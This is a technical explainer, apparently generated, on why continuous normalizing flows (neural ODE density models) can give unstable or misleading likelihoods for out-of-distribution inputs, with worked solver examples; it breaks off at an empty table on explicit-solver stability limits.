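# Numerical instability of neural ODE flows on inputs far from their training data

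## How does an ODE-based density model score an input?

A continuous normalizing flow, or continuous flow, models the probability distribution behind a set of data. Given an input such as an image, it returns a probability density, which should be high for inputs like the training data and low for others. It computes this density by solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE) that describes how a point moves. A neural network sets the point's speed and direction at every place and time. Any model whose output is the solution of such an equation is a neural ODE.

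Density models are used to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, by flagging inputs that get a low density. Training shapes a continuous flow's network only around the paths that training data follow through the equation, and an OOD input can start a path elsewhere. The equation may be hard to solve there, so the solver may return a wrong density, run for a very long time or stop with an error. Few published studies measure these failures directly in continuous flows. Much of the evidence comes from layered flows, an older family built from a fixed stack of invertible layers, and some of the argument is inferred from how numerical solvers work.

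### From one invertible function to a differential equation

Take a random number z from a standard Gaussian and double it. The result spreads over twice the range, so the density along the way halves. The change-of-variables formula extends this to any smooth invertible function g that turns a D-dimensional point z into x = g(z):

$$\log p(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(z) - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\right|$$

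Here p_base is the base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The Jacobian ∂g/∂z is the D×D matrix of derivatives of each output coordinate with respect to each input coordinate, and its determinant measures how much g expands volume near z. To score x, the model runs g backwards to find z, evaluates p_base at z, and corrects for the expansion.

The determinant takes the most computation. For a general D×D matrix, the number of operations grows as D³, and even a 32×32 colour image has D = 3,072. Layered flows such as RealNVP and Glow restrict each layer to a form whose determinant is easy to compute.

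Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, took another way out. They started from residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. With ever more layers and ever smaller corrections, the stack turns into a differential equation:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z(t), t)$$

The network computes the vector field f. The variable t is an artificial time that runs from 0 at the base distribution to 1 at the data. Solving the ODE forwards from a random base point produces a sample, and solving it backwards from an input recovers that input's base point.

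The determinant becomes much simpler in this limit. Over a short time h the flow moves z to z + h·f(z, t), and the Jacobian of that small move is I + hJ, where I is the identity matrix and J = ∂f/∂z. Its determinant is 1 + h·Tr(J) plus terms in h² and higher. Tr(J), the Jacobian trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of J. As h shrinks only the trace survives, which gives the instantaneous change of variables:

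$$\frac{d \log p(z(t))}{dt} = -\mathrm{Tr}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)$$

Where the trace is positive, neighbouring points spread apart and the density along the path falls.

Chen and colleagues prove the formula assuming that f has a finite Lipschitz constant in z, which caps the factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. Exactly one solution then passes through each point, so the flow is invertible whatever the network's architecture. This guarantee covers only the exact solution, and the theorem does not bound the error of a numerical solver. The Lipschitz constant can also be very large while still being finite.

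Scoring runs from data to base. Write s = 1 − t for the time elapsed since the data end, and ℓ for the trace accumulated so far. The computer then solves two equations together:

$$\frac{dz}{ds} = -f(z, 1-s), \qquad z = x \text{ at } s=0$$

$$\frac{d\ell}{ds} = \mathrm{Tr}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right), \qquad \ell = 0 \text{ at } s=0$$

At s = 1 the score is log p(x) = log p_base(z) − ℓ. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen et al., 2022) gives the equations in this form. The system has D + 1 unknowns, the D coordinates of z and ℓ, which depends on all of them. An error in z therefore affects the score in two ways. It changes the end point at which log p_base is evaluated, and it makes the solver add up the trace along the wrong path.

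### Solving the equation in steps

For a neural vector field there is normally no formula for the solution, so a solver advances in small steps. The simplest is the Euler step. It evaluates the right-hand side once and moves in a straight line for a time h:

$$z \leftarrow z - h\, f(z, 1-s), \qquad \ell \leftarrow \ell + h\, \mathrm{Tr}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)$$

Both updates use the old z. If the field bends during the step, the straight line misses the bend.

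Runge–Kutta methods evaluate the field several times within a step. The common fourth-order version computes one slope at the start of the step, two at the midpoint and one at the end, then moves along their weighted average, with the midpoint slopes counting double. *From Discrete Transformations to Continuous Flows* (Fuge, 2025) writes out this method in code. For a smooth field, halving the step size roughly halves the total error of Euler's method and reduces the fourth-order method's by a factor of about sixteen.

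Both methods work as fixed-step solvers, with step lengths set in advance. An adaptive solver sets each step length using an estimate of its error, typically found by comparing two solutions of different order computed from the same slopes. It discards the step and tries a shorter one if the estimate exceeds the tolerance, and can lengthen the next step if the estimate is well below it. The tolerance has an absolute part and a part relative to the size of the solution. A widely used adaptive solver is dopri5, named after Dormand and Prince.

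The usual measure of computation is the number of function evaluations (NFE), which counts how many times the solver calls the network during one solve. Euler's method calls it once per step, and the fourth-order method calls it four times. With an adaptive solver, the count depends on the input. *FFJORD* (Grathwohl, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports roughly 70 to 100 evaluations on two-dimensional toy data. *FALCON* (Rehman, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of thousands of evaluations per sample for an accurate likelihood in molecular models.

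### A one-dimensional example

Let the base distribution be a standard Gaussian and the vector field be f(z, t) = a·z, with a = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. From base to data, the exact solution multiplies every point by e^a = 2, so the model's density is a Gaussian with standard deviation 2. The Jacobian is the constant a, so ℓ ends at 0.693 for every input.

The model scores x = 3 by following the flow back to z = 1.5, where the log-density of a standard Gaussian is −0.919 − 1.5²/2 = −2.044. Subtracting ℓ gives log p(3) = −2.737, which matches the textbook formula for a Gaussian of standard deviation 2.

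Now let a solver do the work. In the scoring direction each Euler step multiplies z by (1 − 0.693h).

| Method | NFE | End point z | log p(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | – | 1.500 | −2.737 |
| Euler, 1 step | 1 | 0.921 | −2.036 |
| Euler, 4 steps | 4 | 1.401 | −2.594 |
| Euler, 10 steps | 10 | 1.463 | −2.682 |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, 1 step | 4 | 1.504 | −2.742 |

With the same four calls, Runge–Kutta has an error of 0.005 and Euler an error of 0.143. Euler's error is also awkward for a detector, because it pulls the end point too far towards the centre of the base distribution and makes the input look more probable than it is. The error also depends on the input. At x = 10 the exact value is −14.112 and four Euler steps give −12.522, an error about eleven times as large as at x = 3, even though the solver is the same and the vector field is exact everywhere.

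Numerical error matters little when the steps are short and the field is easy to integrate. In a similar two-dimensional test, Fuge used 200 Runge–Kutta steps on a linear field that contracts towards the origin and found an average log-density error of about 0.000004.

### Estimating the trace in high dimensions

In one dimension the trace is a single derivative. In D dimensions an exact trace takes about as much work as D calls of the network, at every evaluation the solver makes. Grathwohl and colleagues replaced it with Hutchinson's estimator, which uses a random vector ε whose coordinates have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated:

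$$\mathrm{Tr}(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon^{T} A\, \varepsilon\right]$$

Multiplied out, the estimate is the sum of all terms ε_i·A_ij·ε_j. It is right on average because ε_i·ε_j averages one when i = j and zero otherwise, which leaves only the diagonal entries. The off-diagonal entries still contribute to any single draw. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (1, 2) has trace 3. If each coordinate of ε is +1 or −1 with equal probability (a Rademacher vector), the estimate is either 3 + 4 = 7 or 3 − 4 = −1. If every entry of the matrix is multiplied by ten, the two outcomes become 70 and −10.

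The general rule is in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026), a review of the field. For a symmetric matrix A and an average over m independent vectors, the variance is

$$\frac{2}{m}\|A\|_F^2 \ \text{(Gaussian)}, \qquad \frac{2}{m}\|\mathrm{offdiag}(A)\|_F^2 \ \text{(Rademacher)}$$

where ‖·‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries and offdiag(A) is A with its diagonal set to zero. A network's Jacobian is rarely symmetric. In that case, as *Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation* (2023) sets out for Rademacher vectors, the average of A and its transpose takes the place of A. The typical error thus grows in proportion to the Jacobian and shrinks only as 1/√m, so one more correct digit costs a hundred times the work.

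Sources disagree about how much this noise matters. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls the effect negligible in practice. Grathwohl and colleagues used the exact trace for most of their test results, but it needed too much computation on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). On those, they found that the estimator added a variance below 0.0001 to the log-likelihood over the validation set. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling* that the variance is high and builds up during each solve. Rehman and colleagues consider approximate estimators too inaccurate for their molecular work and compute the full Jacobian.

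Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Lipman and colleagues point out that averaging the estimator over a large test set gives a good overall value, which is enough for comparing models. A detector has to judge inputs one at a time, so this averaging doesn't help it. The assessments of the estimator also rest on data of the kind the models were built for. The claim that the score gets noisier on OOD inputs, if the Jacobian is larger there, is inferred from the variance formula rather than measured.

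Newer methods reduce the noise in the trace estimate. Liu and colleagues adopt Hutch++, which computes the contribution of the largest eigenvalues directly and uses random vectors only to estimate the remainder. In *StAD*, Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the trace without computing the Jacobian. That network learns from points on the paths between data and noise, so it would also be extrapolating on an unfamiliar input.

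### The FFJORD scoring algorithm

FFJORD, the model that Grathwohl and colleagues built on this estimator, scores a batch of inputs as follows.

1. The algorithm takes the vector field, a start time, a stop time and the inputs x. The start is the data end and the stop is the base end, so the field here points from data to base and equals −f in the notation above.
2. It draws one noise vector ε per input, before the solve begins.
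3. It defines a combined right-hand side for the solver to call. Each call first evaluates the network at the current point, which gives the velocity.
4. The same call then computes the row vector εᵀ(∂f/∂z) by automatic differentiation. This costs about as much as evaluating the network and never builds the full Jacobian.
5. The product of that row with ε is the trace estimate. The call returns the velocity together with minus this estimate.
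6. The solver integrates the pair from (x, 0) and returns the base point z and the accumulated change in log-density.
7. The algorithm subtracts that change from log p_base(z) and returns the result.

The minus sign in line 5 and the reversed field cancel, so the accumulated change is the ℓ defined earlier. The algorithm is correct, but the original's displayed equation for the joint system labels the second solution with the wrong sign, and Fuge repeats the error.

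ε is drawn only once per solve because fresh noise at every call would change the right-hand side each time the solver evaluated it, and an adaptive solver could not separate that variation from numerical error. With ε fixed, the solver integrates an ordinary deterministic equation, and the estimate stays unbiased because averaging over ε and integrating over time can be done in either order. However, errors at successive moments share the same ε and may not cancel along the path. Scoring the same input again with a new ε therefore gives a somewhat different number, even with a perfect solver.

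### Two ways of training the vector field

The original training method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the network's weights to raise the average log p(x) over the training data. Each training step solves the joint equation for a batch of examples. Chen and colleagues then compute the gradient with respect to the weights by solving a second differential equation, the adjoint equation, backwards in time. Training this way is slow, and Grathwohl and colleagues also saw the number of function evaluations (NFE) grow during training. Their image models took about five days to train on six GPUs.

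Flow matching removes the solver from training. Lipman and colleagues draw a data point x₁, a noise point x₀ and a random time t, and place a point on the straight line between the two. Leaving out a small constant that keeps a little noise at the data end, the network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\left\| f\big((1-t)x_0 + t x_1,\ t\big) - (x_1 - x_0) \right\|^2$$

Training is ordinary regression, in which the model predicts a line's direction from a point on the line. Many lines with different directions pass close to any given point, so the least-squares fit predicts their average direction. Because of this averaging, the model's paths can curve even though every training line is straight. Lipman and colleagues prove that the averaged field carries the noise distribution very nearly to the data distribution. On CIFAR-10, their model needed an average of 142 evaluations to generate a sample,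 compared with 274 for the same architecture trained with a standard diffusion loss.

Computing a likelihood requires the ODE solver again. Lipman and colleagues score test images with dopri5 at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, and *Carré du champ flow matching* (2025) evaluates held-out data using the same change-of-variables formula with Hutchinson's estimator. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, also have an equivalent ODE, and Jagwani and colleagues treat diffusion and flow models alike for scoring.

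Maximum likelihood training runs the solver on every training example in the scoring direction, so an equation that is hard to solve on the training data makes training slow or causes it to fail. Flow matching trains without running the solver, so difficulty first appears when the finished model generates or scores something. Neither method runs the solver on out-of-distribution inputs during training.

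### From a likelihood to a detector

The simplest detector flags every input whose log p(x) falls below a threshold. A common way to set the threshold is to score held-out in-distribution data and accept a fixed share of false alarms. In the Gaussian example, 5% of in-distribution inputs lie more than 3.92 from zero, so accepting 5% false alarms puts the threshold at log p(3.92) = −3.533. The detector then passes the input 3 and flags the input 10.

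For images, papers usually report bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of dimensions:

$$\mathrm{BPD}(x) = -\frac{\log p(x)}{D \ln 2}$$

A lower score in bits per dimension means a more likely input. The input 3 scores 2.737/0.693 = 3.95 bits per dimension. Dividing by the number of dimensions, D, makes large differences in density look small. On a CIFAR-10 image, 0.01 bits per dimension corresponds to 21 units of natural log-likelihood, a factor of more than a billion in density. The score also depends on the evaluation procedure, so scores are comparable only when the procedure is the same. Pixel values are whole numbers, so evaluators add random noise to them before applying a continuous density. With the same model on CIFAR-10, Lipman and colleagues get 3.11 bits per dimension using one noise draw per image and 2.99 using fifty.

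Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to evaluate a detector without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a more anomalous score than a random in-distribution one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose the in-distribution inputs are −1, 0.5 and 3, and the OOD inputs are 2 and 10. The OOD input has the lower density in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. If the OOD inputs were 0.1 and 0.2 instead, the AUROC would be 0 even though every likelihood is exact. This is a small example of what researchers call the likelihood paradox.

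Solver error can also change a detector's decision. The input 4.1 has an exact log-density of −3.713, which is below the threshold, so it raises an alarm. Four Euler steps give −3.446, and the input passes. Recomputing the threshold with the same four-step solver raises the threshold to −3.289, so 4.1 raises an alarm again. This works because Euler shrinks every end point by the same factor, which preserves the ranking of inputs. With a neural vector field, the ranking is not guaranteed to be preserved, since the error can be tiny along the paths of the training data and large elsewhere.

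## Why can the learned flow misbehave far from the training data?

A continuous flow's network returns a velocity even at points that no training example came near, and the solver uses those velocities like any others. The size of the error in an OOD input's score depends on the vector field in regions that training did not shape, and on how strongly the differential equation magnifies errors.

### What the training objectives leave open

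In maximum likelihood training, the loss depends on the network only through its velocity and Jacobian trace along the paths from the training inputs to the base distribution. Changing the vector field outside a thin tube around these paths therefore leaves the loss unchanged.

Training constrains the flow indirectly away from the data. If the flow maps every base point to some point in data space, the model's density integrates to one, so raising the density on the training data lowers the total probability elsewhere. This limits how much probability lies away from the data, but the vector field there can still vary as abruptly as the network allows.

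*Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same objective for layered flows. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the factors by which the map stretches or shrinks space in different directions, so the loss strongly penalises factors near zero. The Gaussian base term penalises end points far from the origin, which discourages very large factors. Together these terms keep the map stable at the training inputs, but neither applies elsewhere. The argument uses only the change-of-variables formula, so it should carry over to continuous flows, though the paper's tests were on layered ones.

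Flow matching trains on points (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, which in practice again form a tube that is narrowest at the data end, even though the Gaussian noise x₀ can in principle land anywhere. At t = 0.9 the noise contributes a standard deviation of only 0.1 per coordinate. In one dimension, a point 1 unit away from every scaled training example is therefore at least ten standard deviations from each of them, and no realistic number of training draws will reach it. Scoring starts at the data end, so an OOD input begins its path where the field has had the least training, and the first velocities determine which regions the rest of the path crosses.

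Two papers on related models make the same point. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, describe the field as "largely unconstrained outside the training support". In their work, the unfamiliar input is the condition the model generates from, such as a weather state, rather than the flow's starting point. Ingebrand, Thorpe and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Transfer of Neural ODEs*, fit neural ODEs to the motion of simulated robots and warn that the networks behave unpredictably once the state leaves the region they were trained on. Neither paper computes likelihoods, so for density models the claim rests on the form of the two losses.

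Far from the training data, the learned velocity depends mostly on the network's architecture. If every hidden layer uses tanh, which levels off for large inputs, the velocity stays bounded however far the input is from the data. A network of ReLU units, which output max(0, u), is piecewise linear, so its velocity typically grows in proportion to distance far from the data. Tsakonas and colleagues argue that neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so an unfamiliar condition close to familiar ones gets nearly the same velocities. If that also holds for density models, failures near the data should be hard to notice. The argument weakens with distance because the bound it relies on grows in proportion to how far the condition is from familiar ones.

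### Four failures with different causes

People often use "instability" for four things that have different causes and respond differently to a better solver.

| Failure | Exact solution | Effect of a more accurate solver |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion or escape | Grows very large, or reaches infinity before the solve ends | Confirms the large value; after an escape there is no value to find |
| Stiffness | Well behaved | Gives the right answer, at the price of many steps or a different type of solver |
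| Accumulated error | Well defined, possibly sensitive to small changes | Reduces the error until rounding sets the limit |
| Meaningless answer | Smooth and easy to compute | Returns the same answer |

Expansion can be correct behaviour. Suppose the training data have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction. The flow has to stretch that direction by a factor of 100 to reach a standard Gaussian. An input 1 unit off centre then lands at 100, and its log-density is 5,000 lower than at the centre, which is correct for a point 100 standard deviations away. But the stretch also multiplies any earlier numerical error by 100. Escape is the extreme case, in which the path reaches infinity before s = 1, so the input has no base point and no likelihood.

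Stiffness is a mismatch between the equation and the solver. For example, if dz/ds = −1000z and z starts at 1, the exact solution over an interval of length 1 drops almost to zero within the first hundredth and stays there. An Euler step of 0.05 multiplies z by 1 − 50 = −49, so twenty steps produce a number with 34 digits. Euler's method is stable here only if the steps are shorter than 0.002 throughout the interval, even after the solution has flattened.

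Continuous flows can also be hard to integrate numerically on data similar to the training data. When Grathwohl and colleagues let an encoder network set the flow's parameters separately for each input, they got equations that were too difficult to integrate, so they had the encoder make only a restricted change to shared weights instead.

Error accumulates because the solver divides the path into steps and the computer stores numbers with limited precision. Behrmann and colleagues show that if rounding in the forward pass of a layered flow causes an error of size δ, the reconstructed input is off by at most δ times the Lipschitz constant of the inverse map, plus any error from the return pass. The same bound applies to a continuous flow, where δ also includes the solver's discretization error.

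The last failure in the table involves no numerical trouble. The field off the data may be smooth and the solver may follow it accurately, but the answer may still not indicate whether the input is familiar. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) give some direct evidence of this in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used F5-TTS, a speech generator pretrained by flow matching on about 100,000 hours of speech, and ran it in the scoring direction on recordings of children to tell mispronounced sounds from correct ones. The density of the base end point alone gave an AUROC of 0.545, close to chance, because the flow carries both kinds of sound roughly to Gaussian noise. Including the Jacobian trace raised the AUROC to 0.641. The solver used 32 Euler steps, so some of the weakness could be numerical, but the end points looked normal.

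### How far can a flow stretch distances?

A finite Lipschitz constant guarantees a single path through each point. The thesis *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) gives the precise condition, from Picard's theorem. The field must be continuous in time, and one constant L must satisfy

$$\|f(z,t) - f(w,t)\| \le L\,\|z - w\|$$

for all points z and w and all times t. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) spells out why this covers the whole interval. Near any starting point a solution exists for a short time, and the length of that time depends only on L. Since L is the same everywhere, the argument can restart from the new end point with an equally long interval, and finitely many restarts reach any finite time.

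The equation for the accumulated trace contains derivatives of f, so Grathwohl and colleagues require the first derivatives of f to be Lipschitz too. A ReLU network doesn't meet this requirement because its slope jumps, but a network with smooth activation functions can.

The same constant limits how far the flow can pull two inputs apart. Let z(s) and w(s) be the paths from two different inputs and let d(s) be the distance between them. Uniqueness means the paths never meet, so d stays positive and has a derivative. The distance cannot grow faster than the difference between the two velocities:

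$$d'(s) \le \|f(z,1-s) - f(w,1-s)\| \le L\,d(s)$$

Multiplying d by e^(−Ls) gives a quantity that never increases:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\left[e^{-Ls}d(s)\right] = e^{-Ls}\left[d'(s) - L\,d(s)\right] \le 0$$

Comparing its values at time 0 and time T gives Grönwall's inequality for this case:

$$d(T) \le e^{LT}\,d(0)$$

Running the argument backwards in time gives a matching lower bound, d(T) ≥ e^(−LT)·d(0).

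Paths of a globally Lipschitz field also cannot reach infinity in finite time. The field's speed at z is at most C + L‖z‖, where C is its highest speed at the origin. *Quantitative Flow Approximation Properties of Narrow Neural ODEs* (2025) gives linear growth bounds of this type for fields with a globally Lipschitz activation function. Applying the calculation above to ‖z‖ instead of d shows that ‖z(T)‖ is at most e^(LT)·(‖x‖ + C/L).

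A finite Lipschitz constant L can still allow the flow to stretch small differences enormously. Over a time of 1, L = 10 allows stretching by a factor of 22,000. With L = 20 the factor is about 490 million, enough to turn a single-precision rounding error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ into an error of 29. With L = 100 the factor exceeds the largest number that single precision can store. The usual upper bound on L can easily reach such values. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) explains that, for a fully connected or convolutional network, this bound is the product of the layers' largest stretch factors. Four layers that each stretch by at most 3 therefore give a bound of 81. The true constant may be much smaller, but computing it exactly is NP-hard.

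The exponential bound is a worst case and often far too pessimistic. In the narrow direction with standard deviation 0.01, the ideal flow-matching field contracts at a rate of up to about 50 just before it reaches the data. With L = 50, the bound allows distances to grow by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. The flow run backward from the data stretches them by a factor of only 100, because the rate is high only briefly.

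A finer measure looks at whether nearby paths separate or approach. Write g for the field in the direction of the solve, and suppose a number μ satisfies

$$\langle g(z) - g(w),\, z - w \rangle \le \mu\,\|z - w\|^2$$

The derivation then works with μ in place of L, and distances grow by at most e^(μT). *Ignoring Blow-Ups for Approximations* (Johnston, 2026) uses a condition of this type to control the gap between a numerical solution and the true one for equations with random noise. Unlike L, μ can be negative. For dz/ds = −1000z, L is 1000 and μ is −1000, so the exact paths converge quickly, while Euler's method with long steps makes the numerical paths diverge. A large L with a small or negative μ therefore suggests stiffness, whereas with a large positive μ the exact paths themselves can move far apart.

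### Components without a global bound

Ordinary networks usually meet Picard's condition because they chain together Lipschitz functions. Two common components break it.

A multiplicative gate multiplies one signal by a function of another, for example z₁·σ(z₂), where σ is the sigmoid function. Its derivative with respect to z₂ is z₁·σ′(z₂), which equals z₁/4 at z₂ = 0 and so grows without limit as z₁ grows. Behrmann and colleagues prove a corresponding result for layered flows. Affine coupling layers, which multiply one part of the input by a function of the rest, have no global Lipschitz constant in either direction, while additive coupling layers, which only add such a function, do. Extending this result to gates inside a continuous flow's vector field is an inference from the derivative above.

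Transformers combine the elements of a sequence using dot-product attention, which replaces each element with a weighted average of all elements, with weights that depend on their dot products. Kim and colleagues prove that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. In the one-dimensional case with unit weights, if the three elements are 0, r and −r, the derivative of the first output with respect to the first input is 2r²/3 + 1/3, which is 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100. A small change in the zero element shifts the attention weights from an even split towards one of the distant elements, and this changes the average more when r is larger. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that local bounds for attention grow with both the input's size and the sequence length.

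Kim and colleagues point out that bounding the inputs restores a finite Lipschitz constant, though the constant then depends on the range. Transformers usually rescale vectors before each attention layer, which limits the range of attention's inputs. The theorem therefore removes the general guarantee, so a bound has to come from the particular network, but it doesn't show that a given transformer flow is unstable.

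A flow can stay finite even if its vector field has no global Lipschitz constant, because growth that is at most linear is enough to prevent escape to infinity in finite time. The sigmoid gate and attention both grow at most linearly, since the gate's output is never larger in magnitude than z₁ and attention returns averages of its inputs up to a linear map. Escape requires faster growth, such as that of a product of two unbounded signals. For example, dz/dt = z² with starting value z₀ has the solution z₀/(1 − z₀t), which reaches infinity at t = 1/z₀ if z₀ is positive but shrinks towards zero if z₀ is negative. *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* (2020) stresses this dependence on the starting point. In a density model, every training input could lie in the region where solutions stay finite while an OOD input starts outside it.

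### Contraction in one direction is expansion in the other

Scoring reverses the sign of f, which also reverses the sign of every eigenvalue of its Jacobian, so scoring pushes points apart in the directions where generation pulls them together.

*ANODE* (Gholami, Keutzer and Biros, 2019) studied neural ODE image classifiers whose training method ran the equation backwards to save memory. For dz/dt = −100z, solving forward is easy, but the paper found that going forward and returning with a 1% error takes about 200,000 steps. With −10,000 in place of −100, no solver can recover the starting value in double precision, because the forward solution shrinks by a factor of e^(−10,000) and the computer stores it as zero. The paper also tested a 100-dimensional field made from a random Gaussian matrix and a ReLU. A round trip at single-precision accuracy took 10,000 steps, and rescaling the matrix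 to a norm of around 1 made the reversal feasible.

This matters for detectors because good samples are weak evidence of reliable scores. If the data lie close to a thin surface, generation contracts towards that surface and damps its own errors, while scoring starts near the surface and expands away from it, which can amplify errors. This is an inference from the geometry, and none of these papers tests it on OOD inputs to a continuous flow.

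### A cubic field, worked through

A one-dimensional field is enough to show most of these effects. Let the base be a standard Gaussian and let the scoring equation be

$$\frac{dz}{ds} = -z^3, \qquad z(0) = x, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The field from base to data is then f = z³ and the Jacobian trace is 3z². To solve the equation, note that 1/z² changes at a constant rate of 2. Hence 1/z² = 1/x² + 2s, and

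$$z(s) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{1+2x^2 s}}, \qquad \ell = \int_0^1 3z(s)^2\,ds = \frac{3}{2}\ln(1+2x^2)$$

For x = 10, the path falls smoothly to z = 0.705, and ℓ is 7.955. The log-density is −0.919 − 0.249 − 7.955 = −9.12. The exact solution causes no problem, and any two paths move closer together (μ is zero here). Because z = 0.705 is an ordinary value for a standard Gaussian, the low log-density comes almost entirely from the trace term ℓ.

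Euler's method with a step of 0.05 replaces z by z − 0.05z³, twenty times in a row. Starting from 10 it gives:

| Step | z |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | −40 |
| 2 | 3,160 |
| 3 | about −1.6 billion |
| 4 | about 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | −infinity (single precision) |
| 6 | NaN |

At step 5 the cube is too large for single precision, so the computer stores infinity. At step 6 it subtracts infinity from infinity and returns NaN ("not a number"). Double precision delays the NaN by two steps.

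The step multiplies z by 1 − 0.05z². This factor lies between −1 and 1 only if |z| is below √(2/0.05), about 6.3. Inputs inside that range shrink in magnitude, and inputs outside it grow at every step. The exact path from 10 falls to 3.0 by s = 0.05, where the same step would be safe, so a solver that took short steps at the beginning would remain stable.

Inputs inside the safe range can still get bad scores, and these come without a warning:

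| Input x | Exact end point | Exact log p(x) | Euler end point | Euler log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | −4.44 | 0.641 | −4.38 |
| 4.472 | 0.698 | −6.73 | 0 | −3.92 |
| 6 | 0.702 | −7.60 | 0.518 | −10.93 |
| 10 | 0.705 | −9.12 | NaN | NaN |

At x = 4.472 (√20), the factor 1 − 0.05z² is zero, so one solver step moves the path to the origin. The trace is zero there, and the solver misses almost half of ℓ. The computed density is about 17 times too high, which puts it above the density at x = 2 when it should be below. At x = 6, the computed density is too low. Recomputing the threshold with the same solver cannot fix these errors, because they change how the inputs rank.

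No ordinary ReLU network equals z³ everywhere, but one could match it up to |z| = 10, where the slope is 300, and continue in a straight line beyond. That field is globally Lipschitz with L = 300, which rules out the runaway acceleration of the pure cubic. Starting from x = 10, the Euler iterates still grow by a factor of about 14 per step and finish near 2 × 10²³. Although z never becomes infinite or NaN, the end point is as useless as the pure cubic's.

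Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009), in *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method*, add random noise to the cubic equation dz/ds = −z³ and prove that the average error of Euler's method diverges as the steps get shorter. The noise rarely carries a path outside the range where the method contracts, but when it does, the path grows so fast that it dominates the average. They also simulated a related cubic equation, with each average taken over 100,000 runs of 1,000 steps. All ten averages were NaN at the highest noise level, and none were at the lowest. Without noise Euler's method does converge, so a short enough step fixes the problem for any single input.

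Johnston proves that exploding paths become exponentially rare as the step size shrinks, and that discarding them restores convergence. The usual alternative, a tamed scheme, limits large velocities by an amount that depends on the step size. With one such rule from Johnston's paper and steps of 0.05, the path from x = 10 stays finite but ends near 5.6 instead of 0.705. Discarding works in the noisy setting because explosions are chance events that carry little information about the quantity of interest. In an OOD detector, there is no noise in z and the extreme starting point comes from the input, so discarding explosions could remove the cases the detector is meant to judge.

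The cubic field also fails when it runs from base to data. A base point z₀ then follows z₀/√(1 − 2z₀²t), the formula Gholami and colleagues use to show that reversibility can fail. This reaches infinity at t = 1/(2z₀²), so every base point with |z₀| > 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 diverges before time 1 and never becomes a sample. In the scoring direction, the whole real line maps to the interval between −0.707 and 0.707, which holds only 52% of a standard Gaussian's probability. The computed density therefore integrates to about 0.52, even with a perfect solver.

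Dividing the densities by 0.52 would add 0.65 to every log-density, so the ranking within this model would not change. Comparing the scores with those of another model would be wrong unless both models' densities integrated to the same total. *Distribution Learning via Neural Differential Equations* (Marzouk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) excludes such cases from its theory of likelihood training by imposing conditions on the field at the boundary of the domain, so that all the densities the model can represent cover the same region. For neural networks, it enforces these conditions by multiplying the output by cutoff functions, which standard architectures lack.

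Squeezing the line into a short interval also loses information to rounding. In single precision, the inputs 10,000 and 100,000 reach the same end point, so a reverse solve cannot recover both, and the round-trip error is huge. Their log-densities can still be accurate because the solver adds up the trace separately along the trajectory.

If the sign of the field is flipped, the solution can blow up during scoring. Under dz/ds = z³, an input of x = 10 reaches infinity at s = 0.005, and every input with magnitude above 0.707 does so before the solve ends. No solver can assign these inputs a base point, because the exact solution has none.

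## How do the solver and its settings change the result?

Most inputs have an exact base point, and their score depends on how well the solver approximates it. For the same network and input, one solver can return an ordinary likelihood while another returns infinity or stops with an error. Researchers have measured these effects mostly on data similar to the training data or on models other than density models, so the effects on OOD inputs are largely inferred from how the solvers work.

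### The stability limit of explicit solvers

The stiff equation in the previous section, dz/ds = −1000z, is a case of dz/dt = λz, which numerical analysts use to test solvers. Over a step of length h, the exact solution multiplies z by e^(hλ), while Euler's method multiplies it by 1 + hλ. When λ is negative, Euler's solution therefore decays only if h is below 2/|λ|. With λ = −50 and h = 0.1, each Euler step multiplies z by −4. Starting from z = 1, Euler's method gives about a million after ten steps, while the exact value is 2 × 10⁻²².

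The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method multiplies z by the first terms of the Taylor series of the exponential:

$$R(x) = 1 + x + \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{x^3}{6} + \frac{x^4}{24}, \qquad x = h\lambda$$

The solver dopri5 adds x⁵/120 and x⁶/600. Any such polynomial grows without limit as x goes to minus infinity, whereas the exponential goes to zero. Every explicit Runge–Kutta method, which computes each slope only from earlier ones, therefore has a limit on its step. The values of x where R(x) has magnitude at most 1 form the method's region of absolute stability. For negative real λ it ends here:

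| Solver | Largest stable value of h times the decay rate | Longest stable step at λ = −50 | Network calls to cover a time of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
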